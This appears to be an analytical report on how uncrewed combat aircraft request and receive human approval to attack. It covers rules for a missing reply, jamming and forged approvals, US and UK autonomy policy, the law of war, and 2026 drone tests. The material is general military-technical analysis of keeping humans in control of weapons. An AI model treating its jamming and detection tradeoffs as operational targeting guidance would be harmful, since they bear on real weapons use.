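The asking distance affects the odds that the target area is still empty at impact, but cannot guarantee it. Suppose cars pass the target at random, one every ten minutes on average, and the weapon flies for 100 seconds. The chance that at least one car passes between the picture and the impact is 28 per cent if the aircraft asks at 55 kilometres and 21 per cent if it asks at 40. The difference is worth having, but half of the delay in the first case is the weapon's flight time. The commander therefore has to judge how busy the place usually is, as well as whether it was empty in the picture.

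*“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) cites a New York Times analysis of American air strikes in Iraq and Syria in which the military accepted that it had probably harmed civilians. In more than half of these cases, someone entered the target area between the weapon's release and its impact, but those cases accounted for only 10 per cent of the acknowledged casualties. At the sites that the newspaper visited, a failure to detect civilians who were already there was a factor in 37 per cent of the accepted cases and nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries. The military is most likely to notice people who walk into its own video, so its records probably overstate the share of cases that involve late arrivals. An updated view of the target would help with late arrivals, but it wouldn't show civilians who had been indoors all along.

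A recent approval can also rest on old information. Before an attack on Tabqa in Syria in March 2017, officials approved four targets in a final review, and aircraft struck them two days later. Hathaway and Khan found that the evidence for one supposed headquarters was a single report from almost six months earlier. The intelligence on a supposed weapons factory was 10 and 28 months old, and showed that the building had once been a bakery. The validity time has to start when the information is collected, even if the target is approved later.

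A second sensor can watch for arrivals as well as movement. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* suggests using one drone to watch the surrounding area for passers-by while another delivers the weapon. After a strike at a funeral in Mosul killed two civilians, the military's assessment recommended an extra aircraft with a wider view. Two aircraft had been available, but both had zoomed in on the intended target. Hathaway and Khan point out that drones were also scarce during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, so commanders often had little footage from before a strike.

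American policy has a rough equivalent of the validity time. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, requires confidence that a system will complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. A system that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator. According to Scharre (2023), a defence analyst, the original version limited only the time. The area limit helps with moving targets, since a vehicle can leave the approved area before the time runs out. Getting further input, however, means sending another request from closer to the target. If the aircraft in the example detects at 35 kilometres that a bus has stopped beside the vehicle, it is 20 seconds from the release point, but a new reply takes 40 seconds.

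## What the aircraft does if no answer comes

An aircraft that reaches its release point without a valid reply has no way to determine why. The request may not have reached the ground, the commander may still be assessing the situation, or an approval or refusal may have been lost on the way back. The aircraft receives nothing in any of these cases, so a single instruction, the no-reply rule, has to cover them all. People have to write this rule before take-off, without knowing which case will occur.

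### Four possible rules

The aircraft can abort and return, hold and ask again, switch to a target that a commander approved earlier, or attack the new target under prior authority. The last row of the table covers the case where the aircraft accepts a forged reply as genuine.

| What went wrong | Abort and return | Hold and ask again | Switch to an earlier target | Attack under prior authority |
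|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request lost | No attack, and the aircraft took the risk of transmitting for nothing | Second transmission, with a newer picture | Attack on the earlier target only | Attack on a target that no person has seen |
| Approval lost | A wanted attack does not happen | The attack happens late, if the second exchange works | The new target escapes | The attack the commander wanted |
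| Approval late | The aircraft has already turned back | The aircraft may take it for the answer to its second request | The weapon may be gone | No effect |
| Refusal lost | No attack, as the commander wanted | The commander has to refuse again | No attack on the new target | Attack on a target that the commander refused |
| Reply forged | A false yes causes an attack, a false no prevents one | The same | A false no diverts the attack | A false no prevents the attack |

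The worst outcome is that the commander sees, say, a bus in the picture and refuses, but the refusal doesn't arrive and the aircraft attacks under prior authority. An aircraft that never asked would have hit the bus too, but in this case someone on the attacking side had seen it and decided against the attack. A request should therefore probably suspend any prior authority over the same target until the aircraft receives a reply. The drawback is that a commander who badly wants the target destroyed then has a reason not to let the aircraft ask.

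Asking again helps less than it seems to, because jamming that blocked the first request may also block the second. Suppose 70 per cent of exchanges succeed. If failures were independent, a second request would raise the chance of an answer to 91 per cent. If instead jamming blocks every exchange on a fifth of the approaches, and one in eight fails by chance on the rest, the first request still succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but a second raises the total only to 79 per cent. The second request also gives the enemy another signal to locate.

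Switching to a target approved earlier is often a safe compromise. It is unsafe if the commander refused the new request but the refusal never reached the aircraft, and the reason for it, such as a ceasefire, applies to both targets. The earlier approval may also be out of date, for example if the commander approved an attack on a bridge six hours before the aircraft asked to attack a launcher.

Military officers already give people authority in advance because links fail. In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, Galey (2026) argues that US Air Force commanders should delegate decisions before communications break down, as the Royal Air Force did in the Battle of Britain, when local stations decided which fighters to send up. But his argument depends on human subordinates sharing the commander's understanding of the mission, which software that matches shapes against a list doesn't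 have.

### Silence as a no or as a yes

If no answer comes, an aircraft under the rule "attack only if told yes" holds fire, while one under "attack unless told no" attacks. The second rule lets a stealthy aircraft stay silent and listen for a veto, provided the commander already knows about the target from another source. Hetherington (2021), in *Autonomous Functions of Unmanned Aircraft with Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that the US military prioritize fully autonomous munitions and "human on the loop" systems, in which a person supervises and can step in. But the aircraft can't distinguish a veto jammed by the enemy from a commander's decision not to object.

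Suppose commanders would approve 80 of every 100 proposed attacks, and the link fails in 30 per cent of cases regardless of their decision. If the aircraft attacks only when it receives approval, it carries out 56 of the attacks they approve, misses the other 24, and carries out none that they refuse. If it attacks unless it receives a refusal, it carries out all 80 approved attacks and six that they refuse.

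Let M be the cost of missing a wanted attack, W the cost of carrying out a refused one, a the share of attacks that commanders approve, and ℓ the share of messages lost. Requiring a yes costs ℓaM on average and relying on a veto costs ℓ(1 − a)W, so requiring a yes is better when

$$\frac{W}{M} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If 80 per cent of requests would be approved, holding fire when no answer comes is the better rule only if making an attack that would have been refused is more than four times as bad as missing one that would have been approved. The rate at which messages are lost cancels out of the comparison, so a worse link leads to worse outcomes under both rules without favouring either.

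That changes once the enemy can choose when to jam. Jamming protects the target if the aircraft needs approval to attack, but blocking a veto only helps the attack proceed. Suppose the enemy therefore jams heavily when approval is required, so that 60 per cent of messages fail, compared with 10 per cent under the veto. The threshold rises from 4 to 24. An attacker may still think that carrying out a refused attack is more than 24 times as bad as losing an approved one, particularly if the attack was refused because of a bus full of people. But each strike lost to jamming will add to the pressure on commanders to loosen the approval rule.

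A regular broadcast can make the veto safer. The ground station transmits a short authenticated message every ten seconds, and the aircraft attacks only if it has received the latest one. To veto the attack, the commander stops the broadcast. The aircraft never has to transmit, and jamming can no longer block a veto. But the defenders can once again stop the strike by jamming. More elaborate messages don't avoid this tradeoff, because the aircraft must either attack or not attack when it receives nothing.

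### Nuclear bombers

The US Strategic Air Command faced the same choice in the late 1950s, when it planned to send bombers towards the Soviet Union on warning of an attack. It adopted a procedure known as "fail-safe" and later as "positive control". The bombers flew to a set point outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. If the command had instead ordered them to attack unless recalled, a bomber with a broken radio might have started a nuclear war. The crews only had to listen, because planners had chosen their targets beforehand.

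The Soviet Union could try to block the order, so the United States built more ways to send it. From 1961 it kept a command post in the air around the clock, and it later added rockets that could broadcast the order from high above the Earth. Bombers that received no order still had to turn back, but President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The comparison with a strike on a missile launcher is limited, because a mistaken nuclear attack is so much worse than a missed one that almost any estimate of W/M favours requiring a yes.

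### How jamming forces an abort

The enemy has to drown out a reply at the aircraft's receiver to block it. As the aircraft closes from 200 kilometres to 50, jamming from the target area becomes 16 times stronger, the same increase as for an intercepted transmission, while a satellite's reply gets no stronger. But the reply comes from above, so an antenna on top of the aircraft can receive it while picking up much less from the ground.

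The reply is also very short. If it is 200 bits long and the sender spreads it over 100 megahertz for one second, then in the textbook ideal case the aircraft can recover it from jamming hundreds of thousands of times stronger than the reply. A full still image sent in the same second and band has 4,000 times as many bits, so it can withstand only a four-thousandth as much jamming. The request is therefore easier to block than the reply, provided the enemy can reach the satellite or ground station that receives it.

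If the defenders intercept the request, they can start jamming at any time before the reply arrives, so they don't have to jam all day. A slow reviewer gives them longer. Jamming has drawbacks for them as well, since it can disrupt their own radios and shows the attacker where the jammer is.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) could add to the pressure on the stricter rule. It directs the US national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. This directive seems to be aimed mainly at suppliers, but read literally, it conflicts with any aircraft that aborts when it receives no answer, because an adversary could prevent its use by jamming. The memorandum also calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor and correct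 them. That is difficult with an aircraft that doesn't transmit.

### What a usable approval contains

The aircraft can safely act on an approval only if it can check by itself that the approval is genuine and still applies.

- *Authentication.* The message carries a code that only someone with the secret key can calculate. If the code is 64 bits long, a random guess has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right. An enemy is more likely to steal the key or get into the ground station than to guess the code.
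- *One target.* The approval repeats the serial number of the request and identifies the picture that the commander saw. Otherwise an enemy could record a genuine approval and replay it later, or the aircraft could apply an answer about one lorry to another.
- *Limits in time and area.* The clock should start when the aircraft takes the picture. The aircraft also needs a clock of its own, because an enemy who can fake satellite navigation signals may be able to fake the time as well. An ordinary quartz clock that is wrong by one part in a million drifts by less than 4 milliseconds in an hour, which is easily good enough.
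- *Conditions for cancellation.* The commander can make the approval lapse if, for instance, another vehicle stops within 50 metres of the target. This works only for changes that the aircraft's sensor can detect.

Refusals need authentication too, because an enemy could broadcast false ones. If the aircraft needs approval to fire, a false refusal achieves little more than jamming. But if it fires unless refused, a false refusal lets the defenders stop the attack.

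The definition of the time limit should also specify whether it applies to release or impact. In the running example, the weapon flies for 100 seconds, so one released within the limit can hit up to 100 seconds after the limit expires. US policy requires systems to "complete engagements" within the intended timeframe, which suggests that the limit applies to impact.

### One late reply

Suppose the aircraft photographs the vehicle from 55 kilometres and asks for approval. The commander approves an attack on that vehicle, within 1 kilometre of where the picture showed it, with release no later than 100 seconds after the picture. The commander sends the approval 95 seconds after the picture, but a relay fault delays its arrival until 120 seconds. By then the aircraft has passed the release point and begun to turn away.

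The approval is genuine and answers the right request. The aircraft's camera shows that the vehicle has moved only 600 metres, so it is still inside the approved area. The only problem is that the 100-second limit expired 20 seconds ago. One argument against aborting is that the limit was based on an estimate of how far the vehicle could drive, and the camera now shows how far it has actually driven.

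The aircraft should still treat the approval as expired. The time limit also covers things the camera can't check, such as whether friendly troops have arrived or how long the commander was willing to assume the road was empty. A commander who wants the aircraft to rely on its own tracking for longer can write that into the approval. The aircraft could ask again, but if it had kept flying straight, it would now be 25 kilometres from the target, and a receiver beside the vehicle would pick up the new request almost five times as strongly as the first.

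The time limit also helps the commander, who can't know whether the approval arrived. If any message can get lost, no number of confirmations can make both sides certain that they agree, which computer scientists call the two generals' problem. But once the 100 seconds are over, the commander knows that the aircraft can't start an attack based on that approval, without the aircraft having to transmit anything.

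### Does US policy require a yes?

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomy in weapons, and officials often speak as if it required a person to approve each attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in June 2026 a department official described it as keeping a human operator in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that this phrase never appears in the policy, and the revision didn't add it. According to War on the Rocks, the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

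What the directive does require is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise it before the flight. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. It calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Applied to the aircraft discussed here, the definitions give roughly these results:

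| What the aircraft may attack without a reply | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Semi-autonomous | No |
| One launcher that an operator selected before the flight | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Any launcher of a given model inside an approved area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Any target its software selects, unless an operator vetoes it | Autonomous | Yes, apart from some defensive uses |

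The directive's definition of a "specific target group" separates the second row from the third. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. How a commander words the prior authority can therefore determine whether the same aircraft counts as an autonomous weapon.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

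### Lost communications in 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" the weapon would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The rule didn't require the aircraft to abort, so it could still attack a launcher that an operator had selected before it lost its link.

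The 2023 version omits that sentence. The Pentagon played down the changes, and ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) describes the core of the directive as unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the new text repeats the old list of possible causes of failure, including degraded communications, jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals).

The deletion probably matters less than it first appears. An aircraft that selects its own targets whenever the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs the senior review under the 2023 text. The 2012 text also required senior review for weapons that fell outside its lost-communications rule. But the 2023 text no longer states plainly what a lost link must not lead to, so designers have to work it out from the definitions.

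Under the current directive, an aircraft that can't stay within its time and area limits must also end the attack if it can't get further input from an operator. But under the directive's definition of failure, minimising risk doesn't mean "never engaging targets", so aborting isn't the default whenever a reply is missing.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that the US military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous although only policy prevents them from acting fully autonomously. For such an aircraft, the no-reply rule may be a setting that someone could change between flights. The directive forbids commanders to make such a change, or to use the weapon that way, without the required approval.

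NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive again and ordered yearly reviews after that. In July, Tan described the update as still pending, and there seems to have been no public report of a new text by early December.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the hurry. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that foreign adversaries could deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Forging an approval would be one way to do that.

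NOTUS reports that a bill in Congress would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law. The bill refers to human judgement but doesn't spell out what that would look like, so the Pentagon would probably still decide what the aircraft does if no reply comes. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers the Senate's proposals.

### British policy

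The United Kingdom doesn't require real-time approval in every case either. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide that involvement by supervising the system live or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The Taranis procedure, in which a commander assessed a picture before each simulated attack, was therefore stricter than the later policy requires.

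A House of Lords committee criticised the government in 2023 for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon and recommended adopting one, but the government declined. Without a definition, it is harder to tell whether an aircraft that attacks under prior authority after losing contact counts as an autonomous weapon under British policy.

### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack, even an approved one, if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or has special protection. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United Kingdom is a party to the treaty; the United States is not, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

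The treaty doesn't specify to whom the problem must become apparent or who must then cancel the attack, although the preceding paragraph of the article addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it said it understood the duty to cancel to bind only people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On that reading, the duty might not bind anyone on the ground once an aircraft is out of contact.

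Those who accept this reading can point out that older weapons, such as artillery shells, can't be recalled, and that this doesn't make firing them unlawful. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* holds that the rules on attacks bind people, not weapons, so a machine doesn't have to make legal judgements. The people who send it have to take precautions beforehand.

But a shell lands within a minute or so of the decision to fire, while an aircraft with prior authority may attack hours later, in a place that has changed. The article also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. A critic can argue that an attacker who chooses radio silence has given up a precaution that was available. But "feasible" allows for military considerations, including whether the aircraft would survive using its radio. The two sides really disagree about how much precaution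 an attacker may give up to protect the aircraft, which the treaty doesn't specify.

More agreement is possible about what the aircraft can detect by itself. If its software can recognise a bus beside the target, its programmers can make the aircraft abort when it detects one. They would be carrying out their own duty in advance, without having to treat the machine as responsible. This covers only what the sensor detects and the software recognises.

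The lost refusal is a harder case for the permissive reading. It has become apparent to the commander that the attack would be unlawful, and the commander has tried to stop it, but the message can't reach the aircraft. Under the British statement, the commander may have done all that the duty to cancel requires. The people who decided that the aircraft should attack if no answer came are much harder to excuse, because they knew beforehand that a refusal might not arrive.

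### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with what a weapon may do when it loses contact. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a few states can hold up an agreement. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years over a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Until at least late 2028, existing law and each country's policy will probably set the limits on what an aircraft may do when it gets no reply.

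## Asking a nearby pilot instead of a distant control station

An uncrewed aircraft flying with a crewed fighter can send its request to the fighter's pilot, who may be 20 kilometres away rather than 400, and get an answer without a satellite or ground station. The US Air Force is developing its collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) to take orders from pilots this way. The uncrewed aircraft still has to transmit, and the pilot is also close to the target's defences.

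### What a short link saves

If a ground station is 400 kilometres away and a fighter with an equally good antenna is 20 kilometres away, the inverse-square law means that a message to the fighter can be sent with one four-hundredth of the power. An enemy receiver that could detect the stronger transmission from up to 400 kilometres away would have to come within 20 kilometres to detect the weaker one.

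The real saving is smaller because a ground station has room for a much larger antenna than a fighter. If the station's antenna collects 100 times as much of the signal, a message to the fighter needs a quarter of the power of a message to the station, which only halves the distance at which the enemy can intercept it.

The direction of the beam can matter more, because if the fighter is behind the uncrewed aircraft, the request travels away from the target and little of it leaks forwards. The Mitchell Institute (2025), a think tank affiliated with the Air & Space Forces Association, recommends this kind of link in *Disconnected by Design*. It argues that aircraft in a small formation may be able to exchange data without revealing their location if they transmit at extremely low power, over short distances and through directional antennas. The F-35 already has a directional link to other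 F-35s.

A narrow beam has to be aimed accurately at the fighter, though. At 20 kilometres, a beam 2 degrees wide covers about 700 metres, and a fighter crossing it at 250 metres per second leaves it in under three seconds. If the fighter has been silent for a minute, the uncrewed aircraft may not be able to tell where to point the beam. The pilot can follow an agreed path, which restricts manoeuvring, or regularly transmit the fighter's position, which gives the enemy more signals to intercept. A wider beam is easier to aim but can be intercepted from more directions.

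### How far back the pilot can stay

The time needed to send a hidden message depends, under the square-root law, on how much better the friendly receiver picks up the signal than the enemy's does. With equal antennas and equal noise, that advantage is the square of the ratio between their distances from the transmitter. The table assumes an enemy receiver 50 kilometres from the uncrewed aircraft, no directional beam, and the same accepted risk and bandwidth as in the earlier example. The message is the small cropped picture of 10,000 bits.

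| Distance to the pilot | Pilot's advantage over the enemy receiver | Time on air to hide the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 25 times | 40 milliseconds |
| 25 km | 4 times | 1.6 seconds |
| 50 km | None | 25 seconds |
| 100 km | The enemy has a fourfold advantage | 6 minutes 40 seconds |

Doubling the distance between the pilot and the uncrewed aircraft multiplies the time by 16. But uncrewed aircraft are sent ahead to keep the pilot out of danger, and Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, expects CCAs to fly at the leading edge of combat in a real conflict. The further ahead they fly, the more they lose the advantage of a short link.

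A directional beam eases this conflict. If the signal leaking towards the enemy is 100 times weaker than the signal towards the pilot, the transmission time falls by a factor of 10,000, and a pilot 100 kilometres back can receive the picture in 40 milliseconds. But the leakage has to stay that low while the aircraft banks and turns.

### What the pilot has to send back

Unlike a reply from a ground station, a reply from a stealth fighter can expose the pilot who sends it. If the pilot is directly behind the uncrewed aircraft, the reply also points towards the target. If the uncrewed aircraft is 10 kilometres ahead of the pilot and an enemy receiver is 50 kilometres beyond it, the receiver gets one thirty-sixth of the power that the uncrewed aircraft gets.

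A 200-bit approval has one-fiftieth as many bits as the cropped picture, so by the square-root law it needs 1/2,500 as many channel uses to hide at the same advantage. But a pilot who wants to stay completely silent can't send even that. This pilot can see the request but can't act on it unless the formation follows a rule that treats silence as consent.

### A reviewer in the middle of the fight

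Removing the satellite link saves only about half a second. A nearby pilot saves much more by already knowing the mission and having the authority to decide. In the earlier example of a moving vehicle, a reply in 40 seconds left a 15-kilometre window for making the request. If the pilot answers in 15 seconds, the window grows to about 21 kilometres. But if the pilot spends 90 seconds evading a missile before answering, it shrinks to 2.5 kilometres, even without the overload of managing several aircraft at once.

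If the fighter's own camera or radar covers the same place, the pilot may also be able to look for the launcher independently, so the uncrewed aircraft can send a position instead of a picture. The 200-byte report is therefore far more useful to the pilot than to someone on the ground. This works less well if the pilot is far behind, because the fighter is then further from the target than the aircraft that found it.

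Staff at a ground station have better access to other information. They can check the target against the latest intelligence, look at how busy a road normally is, or ask a lawyer. A pilot can receive some of this by broadcast but can't ask follow-up questions without transmitting. This could matter a great deal when the target is a lorry in a village, though it may not matter much when the target is an enemy fighter over the sea.

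The pilot also has a personal stake in the answer. If the proposed target is a missile site that can reach the fighter, refusing the attack may leave the pilot in danger. The pilot therefore has good reason to study the target closely, but also a strong incentive to accept weak evidence that it is a missile site. A reviewer on the ground doesn't face that pressure but may underestimate how much a delay endangers the people in the air.

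If the defenders shoot down the fighter, the uncrewed aircraft loses the pilot who was supposed to answer its request, probably when it most needs a decision. Naming a second pilot in advance helps only if the aircraft can tell when authority has passed to that pilot.

### From "live, live, die" to the 2026 statements

The US Air Force described its concept to reporters at the Pentagon in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*, Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel promised "a person that consents to weapons coming off an airplane". He imagined an airman looking at several possible targets and telling the drone "live, live, die", so it would attack only the last.

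Major General R. Scott Jobe expected a person in a nearby cockpit to press a button or mark a target on a screen, "at least early on". He described the drone as an extension of the fighter's weapons bay. He also thought a human might need to approve the use of some non-kinetic tools, which include electronic warfare and cyberattacks, because they could do as much harm as a missile if they went wrong.

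The two generals described slightly different arrangements. Kunkel spoke of consent, while Jobe spoke first of a human "on the loop", which usually means the human can veto an action, and then of one "in or on the loop".

"Live, live, die" also assumes that the pilot can already see the targets. If the pilot got them from the fighter's sensors or another aircraft, the drone could stay silent and wait for its order. If only the drone has seen the targets, it has to send three reports before the pilot can judge any of them.

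In February 2026, as tests with inert missiles began, the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* repeated that a human "retains authority over weapons release decisions". In July, its *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* used stronger wording, stating that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision belongs to a human operator who keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times.

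Neither statement requires this person to be in a nearby cockpit. "At all times" is also hard to reconcile with radio silence, because a silent aircraft gives its operator no feedback. In CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?*, written by a researcher and three military officers, command includes directing others, while control depends on feedback about what is happening.

The July release also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This could mean only that the software times the release after a human approves one target, as the X-45A's did in 2004. It could also cover permission to attack any enemy aircraft inside a given area for the next ten minutes. The Air Force has not published the parameters, so it is unclear from the phrase how much each human decision covers.

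### What the 2026 tests showed

At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, testers use two XQ-58s, uncrewed jets roughly the size of a CCA, to try out software and tactics. Aerospace America (2026) reports that they began with simple navigation, moved on to one-against-one interceptions and most recently flew a two-against-two exercise beyond visual range. An F-15E and an F-16 worked with both XQ-58s in that exercise, which was mainly intended to study a pilot's workload and awareness when managing uncrewed aircraft while flying a fighter.

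Major Trent McMullen, who leads this work, told a conference in San Diego that his teams require the software to request permission before simulated shots. This applies even to agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which improve by trial and error. This work comes closest to testing the request discussed here, but the published account omits the flight dates, who answered the requests, how long the answers took and whether anyone refused. McMullen also said that integration with old hardware and data links had been harder than creating the agents.

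The first missile came from a YFQ-44A, built by the American company Anduril. The Air Force announced the shot on 15 July, but the code on the official photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* begins with 260710, which suggests the shot took place on 10 July. The aircraft fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target" that existed only in software. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the missile was inert.

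Anduril gave the fullest account of who decided to fire. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the company's software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired as instructed. The operator gave an order rather than replying to a request, so the aircraft did not have to find a target and request permission to fire.

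Anduril called the shot "beyond-line-of-sight", which may describe either the operator's link or the distance to the target. If it describes the link, the order went through a satellite or another relay, the arrangement that a nearby pilot is supposed to replace. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) reports that the Air Force's chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, declined to give more details, citing operational security.

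In early October, an F-22 pilot flying nearby directed a single YFQ-44A drone in flight. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives", which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside CCAs during the summer without controlling them. It is unclear from reports of the October flight whether the pilot had to approve each simulated attack separately.

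Two demonstrations with the MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, provide more detail about the link. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20 over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* identifies the equipment as data links and software-defined radios from L3Harris, with one radio in each aircraft. In a later exercise, described in General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*, an F-22 sent an MQ-20 orders to patrol and to engage airborne threats. The accounts of these demonstrations do not include how far away an enemy could have detected the signals.

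The other US design, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, fired an AIM-120 in November. According to D'Urso (2026) in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, the test took place over the Navy's range at China Lake, where the X-45A had dropped its bomb 22 years earlier. The target was again digital. Rogoway quotes the Air Force as saying that earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out "operator commands" precisely, but he does not mention where the operator was during the shot. In February, a ground operator had controlled the same type of aircraft for a flight of more than four hours, according to Military Times (2026).

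| Test | Human decision | Where the person was | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQ-58 flights, reported in 2026 | Someone had to permit simulated shots | No public information | No public information |
| YFQ-44A missile, July | An operator ordered the attack | The Air Force declined to give details | Possibly beyond line of sight |
| F-22 with YFQ-44A, October | A pilot gave general orders for simulated combat | In the F-22 | No public information |
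| YFQ-42A missile, November | Official policy required a human decision | No public information | No public information |

As far as public reports show, no pilot in a nearby American fighter has approved a real missile shot by a CCA. Tests have demonstrated a request for permission, control from a cockpit and a missile launch, but only separately. Both missiles fired were air-to-air weapons, and an enemy aircraft's track takes far less data to send than a picture of a launcher beside a road.

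Approval will also become harder to organise as formations grow. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported the first flight in which CCAs flew together and practised long-range air combat. If two of them request permission to fire at the same target, the pilot has to make clear which one may fire.

### Cockpit or command centre

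CSIS recommends that control of the drones depend on the type of mission. It recommends control from the cockpit for fights that change quickly, such as air combat and attacks on air defences, because the pilot notices changes first. For attacks on supply lines, it prefers control from a command centre, where staff can see more of the campaign and coordinate aircraft with missiles fired from ships or land. It makes an exception for missions that search an area for mobile ground units, which it prefers to control from the cockpit.

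This division favours the pilot for most targets that need a request, such as a mobile launcher that only the drone has seen. But CSIS based its advice on three fictional campaigns, not experiments, and called for war games and exercises to test that advice. It was also more concerned with speed and coordination than with staying hidden. It recommends giving pilots high-bandwidth, low-delay links, which would make emissions control harder.

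CSIS assumes in its scenarios that both sides can still use space and cyber capabilities to support their forces after a month of war. The Mitchell Institute, however, expects China to attack American communications from the start. It warns that aircraft deep in defended airspace won't be able to call distant headquarters, because the enemy could detect and locate the transmissions. It proposes many small formations that communicate internally but can fight without outside contact. Headquarters would broadcast orders and information one way, and the crews of stealth aircraft would receive them without transmitting and decide what to do.

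On that assumption, a pilot is the only person who can answer a request in time. Headquarters must delegate the authority to approve weapons release before the formation loses contact, and the delegation has to cover targets that nobody has found yet. Authority must still be given in advance, but to a human who can interpret the instructions rather than to software. Headquarters could also withdraw the authority through a one-way broadcast.

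The institute is affiliated with the Air & Space Forces Association, which promotes the interests of the US Air Force and Space Force. This matters in judging the paper's call for more of the stealthy crewed aircraft on which its concept relies. The case for short links is less affected by the affiliation, because their advantage follows from the inverse-square law. The paper also cautions that enemies will probably find ways to detect many of the transmissions that are hard to detect today.

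It also argues that CCAs won't avoid the problem, because they will still depend on connectivity and real-time collaboration and can't replace a crewed aircraft's judgement. If a formation loses its internal link, the pilot can therefore still fight, but the uncrewed aircraft fall back on their no-reply rule.

### A relay aircraft further back

The request can also go to a relay aircraft, which receives it near the fight and passes it on from a safer place. General Atomics' *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat* describes a column of aircraft many miles long in which jamming cuts the satellite links of those at the front. An aircraft at the back, outside the jamming, shares its satellite link with the others. This is General Atomics' view of the future, and the company sells the aircraft that would make up much of the column.

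A relay lets a person on the ground answer without the front aircraft having to reach a satellite. Two aircraft at 10,700 metres can in principle have a line of sight across about 850 kilometres, so the relay can stay well back. But the front aircraft must transmit 225 times as much power to reach a relay 150 kilometres away as to reach a fighter 10 kilometres away with the same antenna. If the relay is a large aircraft whose antenna collects 25 times as much of the signal, the difference falls to a factor of nine.

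| | Ground station | Nearby fighter | Relay further back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power the request needs | Most on a direct link, unless a large antenna makes up for the distance | Least, if the pilot stays close | More than to the fighter |
| Risk from sending the reply | Low | The pilot may reveal the fighter | Lower than for the fighter, but the last leg still reaches towards the defences |
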